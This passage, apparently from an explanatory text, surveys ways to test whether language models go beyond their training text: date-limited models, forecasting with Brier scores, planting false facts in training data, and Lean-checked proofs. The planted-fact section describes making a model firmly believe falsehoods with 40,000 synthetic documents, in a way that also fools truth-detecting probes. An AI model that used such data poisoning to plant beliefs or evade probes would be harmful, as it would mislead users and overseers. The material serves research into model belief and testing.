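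They also measured how common such leaks are, using 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. The conversational version of Talkie gave the right year and further correct details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for almost none of those after it. When the graders ignored the year, the figures were 53.3% before the cutoff and 0.9% after it. Leaks are therefore rare, but a single one could spoil a test of whether a model can make a particular discovery.

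Post-training can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's replies, and after this training one early version replied in numbered lists. To guard against this, Luo and colleagues built the answers in their training examples using only words from a pre-1913 source and a short list of words such as "the".

#### What the models answer

When asked whether there would be a second world war, Talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it also warned of possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Japan did invade Manchuria in September 1931, but the warnings are weak evidence of foresight because people were already writing about these tensions in 1930. The wrong answer about a world war is also only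 weak evidence against foresight, since a careful reader in 1930 might reasonably have thought another one unlikely.

Talkie predicted that in 2026 steamships would connect London and New York in ten days, but by 1930 the fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five. Someone extrapolating from the latest facts would not have made this prediction. It reads more like an imitation of older books about the future, as you would expect from a model that matches a collection spanning many decades.

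These models also do not reliably indicate when they cannot answer a question. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that gave grammatically flawless but completely wrong answers, explaining the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade.

The clearest sign that a date-limited model can go beyond its sources comes from a programming test. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example functions in Python, a modern programming language, and allowed them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some of the problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, one of the models, Talkie, was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. It wrote the decoding function, which was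 not in its training text, by changing a plus sign to a minus, so nearly all of the program came from the prompt.

Failures are hard to interpret because date-limited models are weak in general. Levine and colleagues report that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. On questions about the past in *Chronologic* (2026), the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6, compared with 94.4 for the modern model Kimi K3. Modern wording also puts date-limited models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while a modern Qwen model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

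### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of this test. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could independently arrive at something like general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein reached in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

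The test separates fidelity to the text from truth unusually well, because nearly everything written about gravity by 1911 relied on Newton's theory. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). His finished theory gives about 1.7, and astronomers' measurements during the solar eclipse of 1919 supported the larger figure. A model could answer 0.83 by repeating Einstein's paper, but to derive 1.7 it would need a theory that its text did not contain.

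The text would still contain many of the ideas and observations needed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The system would have to combine these, as Einstein did.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the mechanism for this. In Zahavy's view, AI systems are already good at finding patterns in data and deducing consequences, or are quickly learning to do so, but inventing a new hypothesis that explains the observations is a different ability. On this view, general relativity is also evidence against the theory that discovery is a form of data compression, because so few observations required it.

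The same scarcity limits what training by prediction can achieve. A correct theory of gravity would hardly have improved predictions of text written in 1911, so the loss does little to push a model toward one. But a model can also reason after training, and Zahavy's argument does not show that it would fail to find such a theory if given enough time and a way to check its hypotheses against known observations.

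*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted a test of this kind. As an alternative, the paper suggests placing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can discover those laws. The training text cannot contain the laws if the tester invents them after the system is trained. The paper argues that if systems succeeded in artificial worlds and on historical cases but still made no comparable discoveries in physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test.

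### Forecasts of events after training ends

Testers can ask a model about future events without training a special one. If a model's training ended in June, no document it was trained on can report who won an election that November. After the election, testers can check the model's prediction against the result and compare it with predictions people made before the result was known.

Testers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

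(p − o)²

averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The score is

[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. Like the reward Damani and colleagues used, the score is best on average when the forecaster states the actual probability. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, forecasting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while forecasting heads with certainty gives 0.40. Post-training that concentrates a model's probability on its best answer would therefore make its forecasts worse, even if that answer were always the most likely one.

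The score can also separate forecasters who are equally well calibrated, like the two rain forecasters described earlier. Suppose that 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives all 100 events a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A second forecaster gives 20 of the events a 60% chance, and 12 of those happen. The other 80 get a 10% chance, and 8 of those happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12.

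A low score can be misleading, because a forecaster can get 0.16 without any information about the individual questions, just by using the average frequency of such events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with this base rate, using 3,000 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. It also compares pairs of models only on questions that both answered, so that neither benefits from easier ones.

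#### Models and human forecasters

*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects 2024 scores on ForecastBench, a test based on real events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, scored 0.096, and members of the public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could also see a human crowd's forecasts.

Forecasting systems then improved quickly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, by November 2025, a system built on language models performed indistinguishably from superforecasters. The two may still have differed slightly, because small gaps in Brier scores take many questions to detect. But the result shows that AI forecasts of unsettled questions can be about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and the underlying models have become much stronger since then.

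The improvement with crowd forecasts may come from copying, since a system that looks up the betting odds and repeats them will score as well as the market without weighing any evidence about the event. It would still be following what people say, though it would be following more reliable people. To show that a system adds something of its own, a tester has to withhold the crowd forecasts or check whether the system beats them.

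#### Leaked outcomes

Testing a model's predictions by waiting for events is slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the events happen. Researchers therefore often use questions whose answers are already known. This works only if the model cannot have read the outcome. Luo and colleagues point out that a model's actual training cutoff can differ from the date its developer states. A model that searches the web may also find an article written after the event. Economists use the term lookahead bias for the error of crediting a model with predicting an outcome that it may have read about.

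Even a moderate leak can change a ranking. If the model that scored 0.136 on ForecastBench had known the outcomes of a typical 11% of the questions, and so scored a perfect zero on them, its average would have matched the public's. If it had known 29% of the outcomes, it would have matched the superforecasters.

Researchers have tried instructing models not to use what they know about later events. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model its memory ends on a certain date. A model that follows such an instruction may stop mentioning the outcome but could still be influenced by it. It is more reliable to use a model trained only on text available by a given date. ChronoGPT is a series of such models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. The safest method is still to record forecasts before the events occur.

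Even then, forecasting tests a model only on questions that will soon have a clear outcome. It does not directly show how a model handles a misconception about medicine or history, where the training text already contains a popular answer.

### Facts planted in the training text

Researchers can also change the training text while the facts stay the same. They write documents that assert something false, train a model on them, and observe what it then treats as true. They know that the claim is false and which documents support it, whereas they rarely know which documents support an ordinary misconception.

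Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to study how deeply models believe what they have learned. For each false fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They planted 24 false facts of four kinds:

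- *Events after the model's knowledge ends*, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- *Earlier events that the original training text contradicts*, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- *Subtle technical falsehoods*, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- *Egregious falsehoods*, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

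They compared this training with two other methods. One stated the false fact in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by Claude. The other, AlphaEdit, directly altered the parts of the model associated with the fact.

#### Three measures of belief

Slocum and colleagues first measured *generality*, or whether a model uses a planted fact in tasks that don't mention it. One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents used the false temperature in such tasks, as did models that had only read it in a prompt, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

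*Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the planted fact for four turns. Models that had read the planted fact in a prompt often abandoned it, but models trained on the documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. More reasoning did not help either. When Qwen3-32B thought for up to about 1,200 tokens, it sometimes recalled that 350 °F was the common advice and still decided on 450 °F.

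The egregiously false facts were more fragile. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that contained it.

The third measure was the model's *internal representation* of the fact. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements on general knowledge, then applied them to the planted facts. The probes usually classified the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except in the most egregious cases. The signal that probes detect can therefore change with the training text alone, so it reflects what a model has absorbed and not the facts directly.

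A stricter test gave a more mixed result. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts that they had not planted, and trained new probes to pick out the false ones. Each probe learned from 59 facts and then classified the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have represented the claim as false. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of those words.

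#### Whether adopting a planted fact is a mistake

These results do not show that models accept whatever is in their training text. A rational reader who found 40,000 consistent documents about Indonesia's withdrawal, and none against it, would also believe it. We would expect the same reader to resist the false law of gravity, because so much other evidence contradicts it.

The models' response to the warning is more informative. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false, belief in the planted facts fell only slightly. All 40,000 documents came from one source, so a reader who learned this should treat them as a single piece of evidence, like the 70 copied documents in the running example. The small drop suggests that the models did not store the claims with a record of their source, which would have let them discount the claims later. However,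 the warning did not identify the false claim, and a model may have had no reason to connect it with cake temperatures.

How firmly a model believes a claim also depends on how it receives the claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept false facts that appear in a special section of its prompt, using 200 to 500 invented documents for each fact. This produced firmer belief than ordinary prompting, but the belief was easier to overturn through repeated challenges than in 25 models that had each learned one fact from 10,000 documents.

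Planting facts is an extreme intervention. The model trains on the false documents together, after the rest of its training. They far outnumber the documents that repeat most real errors, and one program writes them all. The method shows what text can make a model believe, but not how often ordinary training text has that effect.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Some questions have answers that nobody has written down but that a computer can check. Unsolved problems in mathematics are the best example. If a model produces a correct proof of one, it cannot have copied the proof from its training text.

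Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows logically from the previous ones. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote its results entirely in Lean. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The theorem is about the permanent of a matrix, a number defined almost like the determinant. It states that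 no method can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

These proofs refute the idea that a system trained on text can only repeat what the text contains, but they do not show that it can do without the text. Most experts already expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, so a model that matched their writing could have answered the yes-or-no question correctly. The proof was new, but mathematicians had already published many of the methods that a proof might use. Others had also been making progress on Navier–Stokes. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

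The proofs are also weak evidence of whether a model is honest or accurate on ordinary questions, because Lean rejects failed attempts. If a system finds a valid proof once in every 1,000 attempts, Lean rejects the other 999, and the published result is correct. If the same system answered 1,000 history questions with the same success rate, users would receive 999 false answers, and no program could filter them out. More capable models were also no more honest in Ren and colleagues' tests.

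### What each test controls

Each design controls one side of the comparison between text and world, and each leaves a different explanation open.

| Design | What the tester holds fixed | Confusion it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date-limited model | The text, which ends on a known date | Recalling a later discovery and inferring it | Leaked documents; the weakness of models trained on old text |
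| Forecast | The date of the forecast, before anyone knows the outcome | Remembering an outcome and predicting it | Copying the crowd's forecast; leaks when testers use past events |
| Planted fact | The world, while the text changes | Learning a claim because it is true and learning it because documents repeat it | Unnaturally large numbers of similar documents |
| Machine-checked proof | The rules of logic, which do not depend on opinion | A proof that convinces readers and one that is valid | A checker that hides the system's failed attempts |

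The program that wrote Krestnikov's artificial mathematics texts fixed both the right answers and how often they appeared. Planting documents could give a tester similar control over ordinary prose. To build the running example, the tester could invent a question and plant 70 documents that answer yes and 30 that answer no. In one version, all 100 authors would report their own observations. In the other, the 70 yes documents would visibly copy a single article. The text share of yes would be 0.70 in both versions. A model that followed the text share would therefore give the same answer to a direct question each time, while a model that weighed the documents as evidence would change its answer from yes to no.
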